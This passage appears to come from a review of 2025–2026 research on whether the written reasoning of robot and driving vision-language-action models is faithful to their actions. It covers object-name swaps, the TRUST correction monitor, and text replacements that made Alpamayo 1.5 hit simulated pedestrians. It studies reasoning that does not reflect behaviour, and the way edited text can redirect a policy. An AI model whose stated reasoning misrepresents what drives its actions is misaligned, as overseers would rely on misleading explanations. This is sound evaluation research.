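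Wu, Li and colleagues call the problem a lack of faithfulness, but their definition requires only that the outcome match the text, which is text-action agreement. SEAL does add a causal link from text to action, because GPT-4o would use the text to decide which movements to approve even if the policy ignored it when generating them. Rewriting "pick up the soup" as "pick up the butter" could then change what the robot does, provided one of the ten sequences picked up the butter. Because SEAL selects movements that match the text, it also carries out a wrong plan more reliably.

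The largest reservation is that the simulator copies used to predict outcomes followed exactly the same physics as the world in which SEAL acted, so the predictions were perfect. Once GPT-4o approved a sequence, the system set every copy to the state that sequence had produced and continued from there. In effect, the robot could attempt each step up to ten times and keep the first attempt that looked right. A real robot cannot undo its failed attempts, so it would need a learned world model or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings to predict outcomes, and any errors in these would reduce the gains.

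GPT-4o also made mistakes, mostly when judging whether the gripper was touching an object or when something blocked the view. Each of its answers took 7 to 10 seconds, but running the checks in the background reduced the average delay to about a third of a second per task step.

### World models that show failed grasps succeeding

Learned world models tend to predict success for actions that would fail, which is bad for safety. Most robot recordings show successful demonstrations, so the training data contain few missed grasps or slipping objects. If the commands close the gripper beside a mug, the model may still generate a video of the mug rising. Even if a VLM describes this video accurately, its prediction of the action's effect will be false.

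Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, tried to correct this without collecting recordings of real failures. They took recorded movements and shifted the gripper's final position, so that some grasps would miss. No true video exists for these altered movements, but people can spot certain errors without one, such as an object that floats. The researchers had people label defects in 44,900 generated videos and trained a VLM to predict the labels. For each kind of defect k, the reward for a new video x is

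R_k(x) = −p_k(x),

where p_k(x) is the estimated probability of that defect. Reinforcement learning then trained the world model to generate videos with fewer defects.

Three people judged the videos that the model generated for 160 altered movements. The share with an implausible interaction between the robot and an object fell from 48.12% before this training to 6.25% after it. The videos also followed the commanded movements slightly more closely, so the model had not improved its score by ignoring the commands. The best competing model, GE-Sim 2.0, had a defect rate of 7.50%, or 12 videos to DreamTrue's 10.

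A generated video can look plausible but predict the wrong outcome. If the gripper closes near the edge of a mug, a video of the mug rising may look as natural as one of it staying put. Li and colleagues therefore also tested whether their model predicted success correctly. They used 240 sequences of commands from four VLAs on three simulated tasks for two-armed robots, at two levels of difficulty. People judged from each generated video whether the task had succeeded, and the researchers compared these success rates with the simulator's results.

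The average error in the success rate was 12.92 percentage points for a baseline world model and 7.08 for DreamTrue. Each rate came from ten sequences, so the error fell from about 1.3 sequences in ten to 0.7. The baseline was too optimistic, especially about weak policies. The line that best fits its predictions is

predicted rate = 0.919 × true rate + 0.087,

so it would credit a policy that always fails with a success rate of nearly 9%. For DreamTrue, the corresponding figure is about zero. This test used simulated robots, and the researchers warn that their model may still produce or reward convincing but incorrect contact when the camera's view is blocked.

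### Ranking policies and choosing a single movement

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a world model's predictions with what real robots did. The model, HF-WM, learned from about 45,000 robot recordings and 83,000 recordings of people using their hands. Like DreamTrue, it was then trained on altered movements, including ones in which the gripper reopens after a grasp. Before this extra training, the model could show a released cup hanging in the air, but afterwards it showed the cup falling.

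The training rewarded both physical plausibility and agreement with the commands, and the researchers found that it needed both. With only the plausibility reward, the model tended to produce movements that contradicted the commands or nearly motionless scenes, in which nothing looks impossible.

They also found that a description of the task could mislead a world model. The generated video might follow the description instead of the effects of the commands. For example, mentioning picking up the mug made the mug more likely to rise in the video. Policies that ignore their instructions have the opposite problem. Tu and colleagues kept descriptions from misleading the world model by giving it the same uninformative sentence for every robot recording.

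To test HF-WM for evaluating policies, the researchers used 90 real sessions for each of six policies. HF-WM received the first image and the policy's commands and generated a video of what would follow. GPT-5 then classified the task as a success or failure. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 and differed by 2.41 percentage points on average.

This is strong evidence that HF-WM can rank policies, though six is a small sample for a correlation. It is weaker evidence that any one prediction is right. If the model wrongly predicts success in five sessions and failure in five others, the policy's predicted success rate is still exactly right. The commands may also have contained clues to the outcome, since a policy that misses a grasp in a real session often reaches for the object again.

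HF-WM helped much less with choosing movements, which requires the individual predictions to be right. On 90 simulated LIBERO tasks, π₀.₅ proposed four action chunks at a time, HF-WM predicted what each would do over the next 16 steps, and a separate model scored the predicted outcomes. The success rate rose from 27.8% to 30.0%. If the researchers ran each task once, that is a gain of two successes, from 25 to 27.

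FOREWARN gained far more from the same basic idea, but its choice was easier because its candidates were complete grasps of clearly different kinds and its world model had been trained on several hundred recordings of the same task. By contrast, four short action chunks from one policy may differ by only a centimetre, and their consequences may not appear within 16 steps.

### Predicting facts along with the movement

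FOREWARN, SEAL and HF-WM use a separate model or a simulator to predict the outcome. A policy can instead predict the outcome while it generates the movement. Quartey, Castro and colleagues (2026) did this in *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* with a type of policy they call PACTS. It predicts facts in the same form as LIBERO's success conditions, such as On(mug, table). A simple template can turn these facts into sentences.

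For every step of an action chunk, PACTS generates the motor commands and, for each fact, a number between 0 and 1. The mug chunk in the first section has seven numbers per row, so adding two facts would bring it to nine. The table shows some invented values.

| After step | Movement | Holding(mug) | On(mug, table) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Gripper reaches the handle | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| 6 | Fingers close | 0.61 | 0.97 |
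| 8 | Fingers stay closed | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10 | Arm lifts | 0.96 | 0.07 |

The policy learns the joint distribution p(x, z | o) of the commands x and the predicted facts z, given the current observation o. To sample from it, the policy starts with random noise for both and refines them together, using flow matching or diffusion.

Generating the movement and the predicted facts together matters when the same scene allows several movements. Suppose a policy could put the mug on a plate or on a shelf. The image doesn't show which the policy has chosen, so a separate predictor that receives only the image may predict On(mug, plate) while the arm heads for the shelf. PACTS generates the facts and the movement in the same sample, so the model can learn which facts go with which movement. Quartey, Castro and colleagues report that in tests on a two-dimensional pushing task and two simulated kitchen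 tasks, joint generation kept performance competitive and often improved both the actions and the predicted facts.

The facts also let a symbolic planner combine skills in sequences that never appeared in the demonstrations. Engineers supply the preconditions and effects of each skill in PDDL, and the system runs this loop:

1. The planner finds a sequence of skills that reaches the goal from the current facts and selects the first skill.
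2. That skill's policy generates commands and predicted facts. The robot carries out the first command or the first few, then takes a new image.
3. The system counts a predicted fact as true if its value is above 0.5.
4. If the skill's intended effects are now true, the planner makes a new plan. Otherwise, the skill continues.

PACTS predicts which facts will hold after an action, so the planner can tell what the robot still has to do. SayCan, by contrast, estimated only whether a skill would succeed. The researchers demonstrated PACTS in simulation and with a real robot that packed coloured cubes into a container.

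The loop's third step can introduce errors because the system marks an effect as true based on a prediction the policy made before the new image arrived. If the policy predicts that the fingers will close on the mug but they miss, the system may briefly treat Holding(mug) as true and end the skill too early. The next prediction uses the new image and can correct the error, but only if the policy detects that the gripper is empty.

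*Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a later dissertation by Quartey (2026), adds two cautions. The numbers are not necessarily calibrated, so facts with a value of 0.9 may not be true 90% of the time. Recognising facts correctly is also different from predicting the effects of the robot's own movement, so researchers have to test the two separately.

### Explanations written from behaviour alone

Outcome descriptions can help a program choose a movement. Text can also help people working near a robot anticipate what it will do next, even if the robot had no part in writing the text. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, generated explanations by observing an agent's situations and actions, without access to its internal workings.

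One method first trains a decision tree to imitate the agent. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. For a given situation, a language model then turns the questions and answers that led to the action into an explanation.

In one example, an engineer robot moves east during a simulated rescue mission. It may be heading for an unexplored room or for rubble to clear, and the move looks the same either way. If the decision tree checks only which rooms the robot has explored, the language model can infer that the robot is searching and will probably pass the rubble without clearing it.

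The researchers first tested whether GPT-4 could predict the agent's next action from this information. For the robot that preferred searching, in ambiguous situations like this one, GPT-4 was right 90% of the time with the tree's questions, 5% with examples of the agent's past behaviour instead, and 30% with neither. There were only 20 situations of each kind, and the method did not always help. For a robot that preferred clearing rubble and was pursuing a short-term goal, GPT-4 was right 40% of the time with the tree's questions and 75% with the examples.

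In a user study, people also predicted the agent's next action more accurately with these explanations than with those from the baseline methods. They found these explanations about as helpful for prediction as a human expert's. The agents moved through grid worlds and a version of Pacman, where only a few actions are possible, so predicting their actions is easier than predicting how a robot arm will grip a mug.

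An explanation of this kind can be useful without being faithful to how the agent works. The decision tree copies what the agent does, but its questions need not correspond to anything the agent computes. Two agents that behave identically but work differently would receive the same explanation. The explanation may therefore be inaccurate in situations unlike those the researchers observed. Readers may not notice, since participants in the study had trouble identifying facts that a language model had made up.

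## Tests on robot arms of whether the text controls the action

Two research teams replaced the reasoning text of the same policy, DeepThinkVLA, to test whether the text affects the robot's movements. Their results seem to disagree. In one study, the wording had a large effect on whether the robot completed its task, but in the other, gibberish worked as well as accurate reasoning.

### How DeepThinkVLA writes and acts

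Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) built the 2.9-billion-parameter policy in *DeepThinkVLA* from π₀-FAST. Every ten steps, the policy first writes a few sentences, one token at a time, about where the relevant objects are and what the robot should do next. It then generates all 70 numbers of a ten-step action chunk at once from the images, the instruction and the new text.

The policy first learned to imitate 273,465 annotated frames from LIBERO. It then practised in simulation with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for completing the task and, slightly, for using the right text format, but not for accurate text. Yin and colleagues argue that this second stage gives the text its influence on the action, because training reinforces the text and movements together when they lead to success.

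The paper's main evidence comes from a test that changed the arm's joint limits, so the robot had to reach the same goals by different movements. The table shows the success rates.

| Version of the policy | With its own text (%) | With the text blanked out (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 64.8 | 60.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 72.6 | 68.8 |

Reinforcement learning made the policy more robust. But blanking out the text lowered performance by 4.3 points before this training and 3.8 points after, so these figures do not suggest that the policy came to depend more on its text.

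On ordinary LIBERO tasks, the finished policy succeeded 97.0% of the time with its text and 96.5% with the text blanked out. A version that never learned to write reasoning reached 93.8%. As with TacitVLA, most of the benefit seems to come from learning to write the text rather than from reading it while the robot runs.

Random text did much more harm than missing text. It lowered average success to 85.1%, and to 60.2% on the Goal suite, where only the instruction determines the task. Yin and colleagues suggest that the policy uses coherent text when available and otherwise relies on what it learned about matching images to actions. That does not explain why the policy did not ignore random text. The policy also succeeded 96.0% of the time on the Goal suite with no readable reasoning, so it must be able to take the task there directly from the instruction.

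### Swapping the names of objects

Trinh and colleagues tested whether DeepThinkVLA follows its instruction or its reasoning when the two name different objects. Their program replaces every object name in a text with another from a list of 29, so "Turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They applied this swap to the instruction, the reasoning text, or both, on the ten tasks of the Goal suite.

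The table uses the stove task as the example, but the success rates are averages over all ten tasks. A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the original task.

| Condition | Instruction | Reasoning text | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Turn on the stove | What the policy writes, about the stove | 97.3 |
| B | Turn on the stove | The same kind of text, with "stove" changed to "cream cheese box" | 76.5 |
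| C | Turn on the cream cheese box | What the policy writes after this instruction | 11.5 |
| D | Turn on the cream cheese box | What the policy would write if asked to turn on the stove | 59.3 |

Each condition had 600 trials, 60 for each task. For condition D, the researchers ran the policy on the current image with the correct instruction, kept its text and discarded its actions. They then gave the policy that text and the wrong instruction, and let it act.

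Conditions C and D had the same wrong instruction and the same starting scenes, so the text must account for most or all of the 47.8-point difference between them. Success rose on all ten tasks, which would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening if the replacement text had no effect and each task's success rate were equally likely to rise or fall. The inserted text had duplicate markers at its start and end, unlike the policy's own text, and this could have altered the size of the gain. But the markers carry no information about which object to use, so they cannot explain why the robot returned to the original task.

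Trinh and colleagues expected the reasoning text, not the instruction, to determine which object the robot acted on, so before running condition D they predicted that success would be 5 to 15 points below the clean runs. The actual gap was 38.0 points. Either the wrong instruction still affected the robot or the contradiction between the two texts disrupted it, and the experiment cannot separate these possibilities. It also cannot show how much of the recovery came from supplying the right text and how much from removing the wrong one. Pairing the wrong instruction with an empty text would help to answer that.

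Gains on individual tasks varied widely around the average. Correct text raised the success rate from 3.3% to 90.0% for turning on the stove, but only from 0% to 10.0% for putting the wine bottle on the rack.

In condition B, where only the reasoning was wrong, success fell by 20.8 points. To see what the robot did when it failed, the researchers filmed five trials of the stove task. In three of them, the altered text named a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was in the scene, and the robot turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, the text named the cream cheese, which was in the scene, and the robot went to the cream cheese and failed. The text in one of these two trials included "Turn the knob on the cream cheese."

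Five trials of one task are weak evidence. If the pattern holds, the 20.8-point loss understates how strongly the text can redirect the robot, because most names on the list refer to objects that are not in the Goal scene. Anyone who can edit the text could mislead the robot as well as correct it.

### A monitor that corrects text as the policy writes it

Trinh and colleagues introduced their errors deliberately. DeepThinkVLA also makes errors of its own, such as writing that it is holding an object when the gripper is empty. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, built a system called TRUST to detect and correct such errors before the policy acts. TRUST uses a second model, separate from the policy, which the researchers trained and ran as follows:

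1. The policy wrote six texts about each scene, with more randomness than usual. The researchers kept the scenes in which the texts contradicted one another, for example about whether the gripper was holding anything.
2. A VLM compared each text with the camera images and labelled it correct or incorrect. A text could fail by misdescribing the scene or by proposing the wrong action. The researchers dropped the unclear cases and trained on 47,298 texts for the robot arm.
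3. The second model learned to predict the label from the images and only the beginning of a text, however short.
4. While the robot runs, this model estimates after every token how likely the text is to end up correct. If the estimate is below a threshold, TRUST changes the probabilities of the next token.

The adjustment considers the ten tokens that the policy finds most probable. An equivalent form of the researchers' rule is

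P′(w) ∝ P(w) · [V_w / (1 − V_w)]^β,

where P(w) is the policy's own probability for token w and V_w is the estimated probability that the text will be correct if w comes next. The exponent β sets the strength of the correction and was 10 for the robot arm.

Suppose the text so far is "The gripper is", and the policy gives "holding" a probability of 0.70 and "above" 0.30. The second model estimates a 40% chance of a correct text after "holding" and 50% after "above". The odds are 0.67 and 1, and their tenth powers are 0.017 and 1. Multiplying these by the policy's probabilities gives 0.012 and 0.30, so the chance of writing "above" rises from 30% to 96%, even though the second model's estimates differ by only 10 percentage points.

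The policy stays unchanged. It receives the corrected text instead of the text it would have written and generates its action chunk as usual.

### More accurate text, but no more success

Claude Opus 5 judged 42.8% of DeepThinkVLA's unaided texts incorrect. TRUST matched the judge's verdicts 85.4% of the time and made some kinds of statement much more accurate. The table shows the percentage the judge marked correct, based on 996 texts for each kind.

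| Statement about | Without TRUST (%) | With TRUST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the gripper holds something | 69.3 | 90.2 |
| What to do next | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| Where things are | 82.2 | 82.9 |
| Which object is which | 94.4 | 93.1 |

The robot did not complete more tasks with TRUST's corrections. Over 1,509 trials on LIBERO-Plus, its success rate was 78.9% without TRUST and 78.3% with it. The corrections turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures. These counts make a true gain of more than about one percentage point unlikely.

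Karnik and colleagues then checked whether the fingers moved as the text described. About 81% of the texts included an intention to grasp or release something. For each of these, they compared the gap between the fingers before the text with the gap during the next ten steps, and counted a change of more than 2 mm as movement. Without TRUST, the fingers moved as described 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% and stayed still 76.1%.

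The researchers also replaced the text in the same 100 trials with several alternatives. Some alternatives reversed one kind of statement, for example by changing "grasp" to "release", and left the rest unchanged.

| Text given to the policy | Success (%) | Chunks with a different gripper command (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own text | 86 | 0 |
| Accurate text | 89 | 19.1 |
| Grasp state reversed | 87 | 26.7 |
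| Object names changed | 87 | 25.8 |
| Positions changed | 88 | 24.2 |
| Action reversed | 91 | 18.8 |
| Gibberish | 90 | 22.2 |
| No text | 91 | 18.6 |

With 100 trials, differences of about five points could easily be chance. But if the text had controlled the robot's actions, telling it to release objects it needed to grasp should have made it fail most of the time, and it succeeded 91% of the time.

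Changing the text altered the gripper command in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the chunks. This effect had little to do with what the text meant, since reversing the stated action changed the commands about as often as deleting the text. On average, none of the edits changed the gripper's closest distance to the target by more than 1.3 mm. Some of the differences in commands may be indirect, because a small change early in a trial can make the gripper close a few steps sooner or later.

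### The same correction in a driving model

Karnik and colleagues also applied TRUST to Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA model that writes a short reason for its next manoeuvre and then plans the car's path. Corrections raised the share of texts judged accurate from 75.9% to 90.0%. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated fewer texts accurate, but the improvement was similar, from 67.8% to 79.5% on 100 scenes.

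This time the behaviour changed too. Of 300 difficult simulated drives, 32 had a collision, down from 46. The model wrote that it would brake, stop or yield 6,066 times, up from 2,701, and the total reduction in speed after these statements nearly tripled. The average reduction per statement rose by only about a quarter, so most of the additional slowing came from the model making these statements more often. TRUST changes only the text, so the text must have been able to influence the driving.

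Across all 888 drives, the collision rate fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be chance. The researchers chose the 300 difficult drives because the uncorrected model strayed far from the recorded route on them, so if its driving varies from run to run, a second uncorrected attempt might also have gone better. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole drop in collisions on those drives, because another method, which chose the best of four finished texts, did not reduce collisions on them.

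### Why the two robot-arm studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks tested. Trinh and colleagues ran their main experiment only on the Goal suite. In an earlier run of condition B on all four LIBERO suites, wrong object names lowered scores by 19.3 points on Goal, 6.2 on Spatial, 4.7 on Long and 3.2 on Object. The average is about 8 points, so a test that mixes the suites should find a much smaller effect than one on Goal alone.

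That does not fully explain Karnik and colleagues' results. When they changed the object names, the success rate rose by one percentage point (95% interval −5 to +7). If their 100 trials covered the four suites evenly, the expected change would be a loss of eight points, just outside that interval. The new names may have mattered less because they referred to objects not in the scene. The filmed stove trials suggest that the policy often ignores such names.

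The instruction was also correct in all of Karnik and colleagues' tests. DeepThinkVLA can take its goal directly from a correct instruction, so accurate reasoning helps little. The 47.8-point gain in condition D occurred when the instruction was wrong and only the reasoning text named the right task. TRUST was never tested in that situation, so it could not have produced a similar gain.

The two studies also changed different kinds of statement. TRUST mainly corrected statements about the grasp and the next action, since the names of objects were already right 94.4% of the time. The camera images usually show whether the gripper is holding something, so the policy depends less on its text for this. But an image of the Goal scene does not show whether the person wants the stove turned on or the bowl moved. DeepThinkVLA may therefore use its reasoning partly as a second copy of the instruction,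 and use the images to control when the gripper closes.

Other results support this interpretation. Trinh and colleagues compared the object swap with a rewrite by a language model and five other fixed or random changes, including shuffled sentences, reversed directions and random words. The swap did the most damage. The main difficulty is that results for nonsense text conflict. It did not detectably lower success in Karnik and colleagues' tests, but it lowered success on Goal by more than 35 points in Yin and colleagues'. The mixture of tasks may explain some of that difference. The random text may also have contained the names of other objects, which would make it more misleading than gibberish.

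A third possible explanation is that ten steps are too few for a stated intention to show in the robot's actions. The text DeepThinkVLA learned from describes the next subtask, and each subtask lasts until the gripper next opens or closes, so the policy can keep writing "grasp the mug" while the arm is still moving towards it. If the approach takes five chunks, a perfectly faithful robot would write "grasp the mug" five times but close its fingers only once, which would count as 20% agreement. The gripper command is also binary, according to the model's demonstration page, *DeepThinkVLA*. Fingers already closed around a mug do not move when the command is to keep them closed.

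This makes the 76.1% of cases without movement weak evidence that the policy ignores its text, but it does not explain why the fingers so often moved the wrong way. When the text said to release an object, the gripper closed in 23.7% of chunks and opened in 8.7%. The policy may have written that it was holding an object and should put it down when it had not yet picked the object up. Closing the gripper would then have been correct, even though it contradicted the text.

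With TRUST, the fingers moved as the text stated in 14.0% of cases, up from 9.0%, and the opposite way in 10.4%, down from 14.9%. The total share of cases with any movement hardly changed, from 23.9% to 24.4%. The same pattern would be expected if TRUST had mostly rewritten the sentences to match movements the arm was going to make anyway, so the improved agreement does not show that the text gained control over the fingers.

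Timing also cannot explain the success rates, which cover whole trials. The best explanation combines the other two differences and is that the text can change which task DeepThinkVLA attempts, especially if the instruction does not make the task clear, but has little control over how the arm carries it out. Testing this properly would require editing object names and grasp statements separately on the Goal suite, with both correct and incorrect instructions, which neither team did.

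### Measuring the overlap between text and action inside a network

Tests that replace a model's text measure the effect on its actions. In *Say the Same, Act Differently*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead examined the internal numbers from which a model produces both its text and its actions. They studied Alpamayo and InstructVLA. InstructVLA is a model for robot arms that writes short statements such as "I will move the cup to the sink" and generates 16 steps of movement with flow matching.

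At each word of the text, the network has a list of thousands of internal numbers. Adding a small amount to some of them and subtracting from others moves this list in a particular direction. Some directions mainly affect the action, and others mainly affect which words the model would write. The researchers measured how much these overlap:

1. They kept the written text fixed and calculated a direction, d, in which a small change to the internal numbers strongly affects the action.
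2. They calculated two directions that affect the text. One makes the words the model has written less probable. The other reduces their lead over the next most probable words.
3. These two directions define a plane. The researchers projected d onto the plane and divided the length of the projection by the length of d.

The resulting ratio is

ρ = ‖P d‖ / ‖d‖,

where P is the projection. One way to picture it is as the shadow of a pole when the sun is directly overhead. If the pole lies flat on the ground, the shadow is as long as the pole and ρ is 1. If the pole stands upright, it has no shadow and ρ is 0.

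The average ratio was 1.87% for Alpamayo and 5.28% for InstructVLA, each over 200 examples. In the comparison with the pole, InstructVLA's action direction is about three degrees from upright. A small change that strongly affects the action therefore has almost no effect on these two measures of the text.

Larger changes gave a similar result. Feng and colleagues removed the part of d that lay in the text plane and pushed InstructVLA's internal numbers along what remained. This changed the model's movements about five times as much as equally strong pushes along the two text directions. The pushes along the text directions changed the word probabilities more than 20 times as much as the push along the remainder of d.

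The text can still help predict the action. The researchers gave another language model, Qwen3-14B, only Alpamayo's written reasons and asked whether the car would come to a stop within 6.4 seconds. It was right for 84.3% of 1,181 driving scenes, compared with 75.5% for always answering "no". But 36.9% of the scenes had a written reason that also appeared with the opposite outcome. For example, "Stop for the red traffic light" can describe a car that is waiting at the light and will drive off a few seconds later.

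Low ratios are to be expected in a space with thousands of dimensions, where almost any direction is nearly perpendicular to a given plane. Random directions had an average ratio of 0.978% in Alpamayo, so its action direction overlapped with the text about twice as much as expected by chance. The two text directions also cover only a few of the ways a text can change. For InstructVLA, the researchers estimated the action direction from one random combination of the movement values and did not search for the most sensitive direction, so the two models' ratios are not strictly comparable.

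The ratio also describes only very small changes, whereas replacing "stove" with "cream cheese" changes the internal numbers a great deal. More importantly, the researchers kept the words fixed when they measured the effect on the action. They found that the action can change while the text stays the same, but they did not test whether changing the text would change the action.

A faithful robot could also have a low ratio. Robot B, the mug-reaching robot described earlier, uses its text to determine which way to reach but estimates distance from the image. Some changes to its internal numbers could therefore alter the distance without affecting the words, and the action direction could be almost perpendicular to the text plane.

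## Tests on driving models of whether the text controls the action

Researchers testing robot arms mostly judge the text's influence by whether the robot completed its task, and chance variation between trials can hide a small effect. Driving models allow a more direct test. Many of them write a reason, such as "stop for the pedestrian", and then output a path for the next few seconds as a list of positions. A researcher can replace the reason, keep the camera images the same, measure how far the path moves in metres, and check whether the car would brake or speed up.

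A model can write a reason first and then not use it. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models, notes that some designs produce the text and the path from the same visual features, without making the path explicitly depend on the text. The text may then explain the action only after the fact.

### Alpamayo and ORION

Most of the tests involve three models that pass their text on to path planning. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1, which writes one sentence linking a driving decision to its cause, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk." An action module, which can attend to both the images and the sentence, then uses flow matching to generate the path as an acceleration and a curvature for each of 64 steps of 0.1 seconds. Alpamayo 1.5 has the same design but was also trained with reinforcement learning meant to make its text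 and driving agree.

At every step, ORION writes down what the scene looks like, which objects matter, and what the car should do. It then processes the images and all of this text together and compresses the result into a planning token that another module uses to generate the path.

### Text that agrees with the driving but does not guide it

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested all three models in CARLA, a driving simulator. In the first test, three language models voted on whether each text called for speeding up, keeping speed or slowing down, and the researchers compared the result with the car controller's target speed. The table shows how often the two agreed in four situations.

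| Situation | ORION (%) | Alpamayo R1 (%) | Alpamayo 1.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing, under 10 m away | 92 | 40 | 47 |
| Stopped car in the lane, 10–20 m away | 92 | 64 | 13 |
| Pedestrian standing in the lane, under 10 m away | 79 | 100 | 100 |
| Red light, under 10 m away | 77 | 87 | 96 |

ORION scored at least 74% in every situation, while both Alpamayo models sometimes scored below 50%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the Alpamayo models' low scores at close range to the cars braking early, so that they were already crawling while the text still called for slowing down.

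The researchers then replaced ORION's text as it drove along an empty street with a green light, and measured how far ahead it planned to be after three seconds. The table compares each replacement with ORION's own text.

| Text given to ORION | Change in planned distance (m) |
|---|---|
| ORION's text from a moment when it had braked | −0.43 |
| The same words in random order | −0.42 |
| The word "depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.82 |
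| "Depicts" 3 times in each answer | +0.23 |
| "Depicts" 150 times in each answer | −3.72 |
| A pedestrian is blocking the lane, so stop | +0.19 |
| The light is red, so stop | +0.22 |
| The road is clear, so accelerate | +0.17 |

The text influenced ORION's path, but not through the meaning of the words. Shuffling them made almost no difference, and a single repeated word had about twice the effect of the original text, which recommended keeping the same speed. When the researchers had the car drive using replacement text, a sentence about a pedestrian in the lane raised its average speed from 6.5 to 8.2 metres per second.

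The handwritten warnings about pedestrians, animals and red lights all lengthened the path by about 0.2 m. They began with nearly the same generic scene description, and Nguyen and colleagues found that this first answer often mattered more than the answers about objects and decisions. Its wording and length seem to act as a cue that ORION learned from its training data.

ORION's high agreement therefore comes from the text and the path both responding to the same images. ORION resembles robot A from the earlier mug example, except that changing robot A's text had no effect. Editing ORION's text to make it stop could make it go faster.

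### A car that brakes for an invented obstacle

Alpamayo 1.5's plan changed in the direction each sentence implied. On the same empty street, a sentence about a stationary car in the lane shortened the planned distance at two seconds by 0.39 m, and one about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 m. A sentence about a clear road lengthened it by 0.08 m. Alpamayo R1's plan also changed in the right directions, but the car and pedestrian sentences shortened the distance by only 0.07 m and 0.04 m.

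These small changes add up when the car follows the plans made from the replaced text. When its text mentioned the invented car at every step, Alpamayo 1.5 was 2.1 m behind its normal position after two seconds, 10.2 m after four and 20.1 m after 5.9. Each new plan started from a lower speed, and the sentence about the invented car then slowed the vehicle again.

On a suburban road, the model also wrote about speed bumps and animals that were not there. It got stuck and did not finish the route in any of its four attempts. When the researchers replaced its text with the sentence about a clear road, it finished every time. This is useful evidence because the model itself had written the text they replaced.

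Replacing text can disturb a model in ways unrelated to the new words, for example by adding a stray marker. To check for this, Nguyen and colleagues converted the text each model had just written back into tokens and inserted it in the same way as the replacements. Alpamayo's planned paths did not change and ORION's changed by less than 2 mm, so the insertion itself had no meaningful effect on the plans.

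The control does not show that Alpamayo 1.5 understood the whole sentence. Both braking sentences began with "Stop for" and the other began with "Accelerate", so the model might have responded mainly to the first word. The researchers report tests with shuffled and repeated words only for ORION.

The simulator may also have exaggerated the effect. ORION was trained on data from CARLA, but the Alpamayo models were trained on real footage. They probably interpret the simulator's unfamiliar images less accurately, which would give the text more influence over the path. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the measured Alpamayo effects as upper limits.

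The camera images also limit the text's influence. The researchers placed obstacles in the simulated road and kept inserting the sentence about a clear road. Alpamayo 1.5 normally stopped for all the obstacles. With the false sentence, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in four of four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped every time for a car that filled the lane. Four trials per case are few, but they show that when text controls the action, a false sentence can cause a crash.

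### Editing the text on real footage

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, avoided the unfamiliar simulator by using real recordings. They tested the two Alpamayo models on 349 driving events in the models' native input format. They also tested ORION and AutoVLA, a model that outputs its path as tokens. For each scene, they edited the model's own text in five ways:

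- Delete removed the text.
- Filler replaced it with meaningless tokens of the same length.
- Swap inserted a decision from another scene, such as "accelerate" in place of "slow down".
- Mistake had a language model rewrite the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right".
- Negate used a template to reverse the decision, for example by stating that there was no need to stop.

A path may shift a little after any change of wording, even if the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore also had a language model paraphrase each text, and they subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. For edit T in scene s, the result is

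Δ_T(s) = D(a_T, a_self) − D(a_paraphrase, a_self),

where a_self is the path planned with the model's own text and D is the average distance between matching points on two paths. If a negated text moves the path by 0.9 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 m, Δ is 0.6 m.

For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table shows the average changes in metres. ORION's averages come from DriveLM, a different set of recordings, and the other models' come from the 349 events.

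| Change | ORION | AutoVLA | Alpamayo R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Filler | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Swap | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Mistake | −0.02 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Negate | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Cameras blanked | 2.41 | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

ORION and AutoVLA reacted more to missing or meaningless text than to text with a different meaning. Alpamayo 1.5 reacted more to changes in meaning. Deleting its text moved the path hardly more than a paraphrase did, while each of the three changes of meaning moved it by about half a metre or more.

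ORION's small numbers are weak evidence on their own, because the edits that changed meaning altered only the justification after its recommended action. They did not change the scene description, which Nguyen and colleagues had found to matter most. The two studies are still consistent, since ORION also did not respond to meaning when Nguyen and colleagues replaced all three answers.

Manalu and colleagues emphasise that the largest effect on Alpamayo 1.5 was only 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras, and describe the link between reasoning and action as weak. But blanking the cameras is an extreme change, and a faithful model should not move its path that far when its text changes. If the text changes from "nudge left" to "nudge right" around a parked truck, a shift of a metre or so may be enough to follow the new text. A better scale would be the distance between the original path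 and one that carries out the edited text. D also measures only how far a path moved, so these figures do not show whether the car did what the new text described.

### Stated directions and removed objects

The same study checked whether each model's path matched its unedited text when the text named a direction. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 66 of 74 cases on the 349 events. Alpamayo 1.5's did so in only 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo R1's in 59 of 121, both about the rate expected by chance. AutoVLA thus resembles ORION in that its text and path usually agree, even though changing the text's meaning has little effect on the path.

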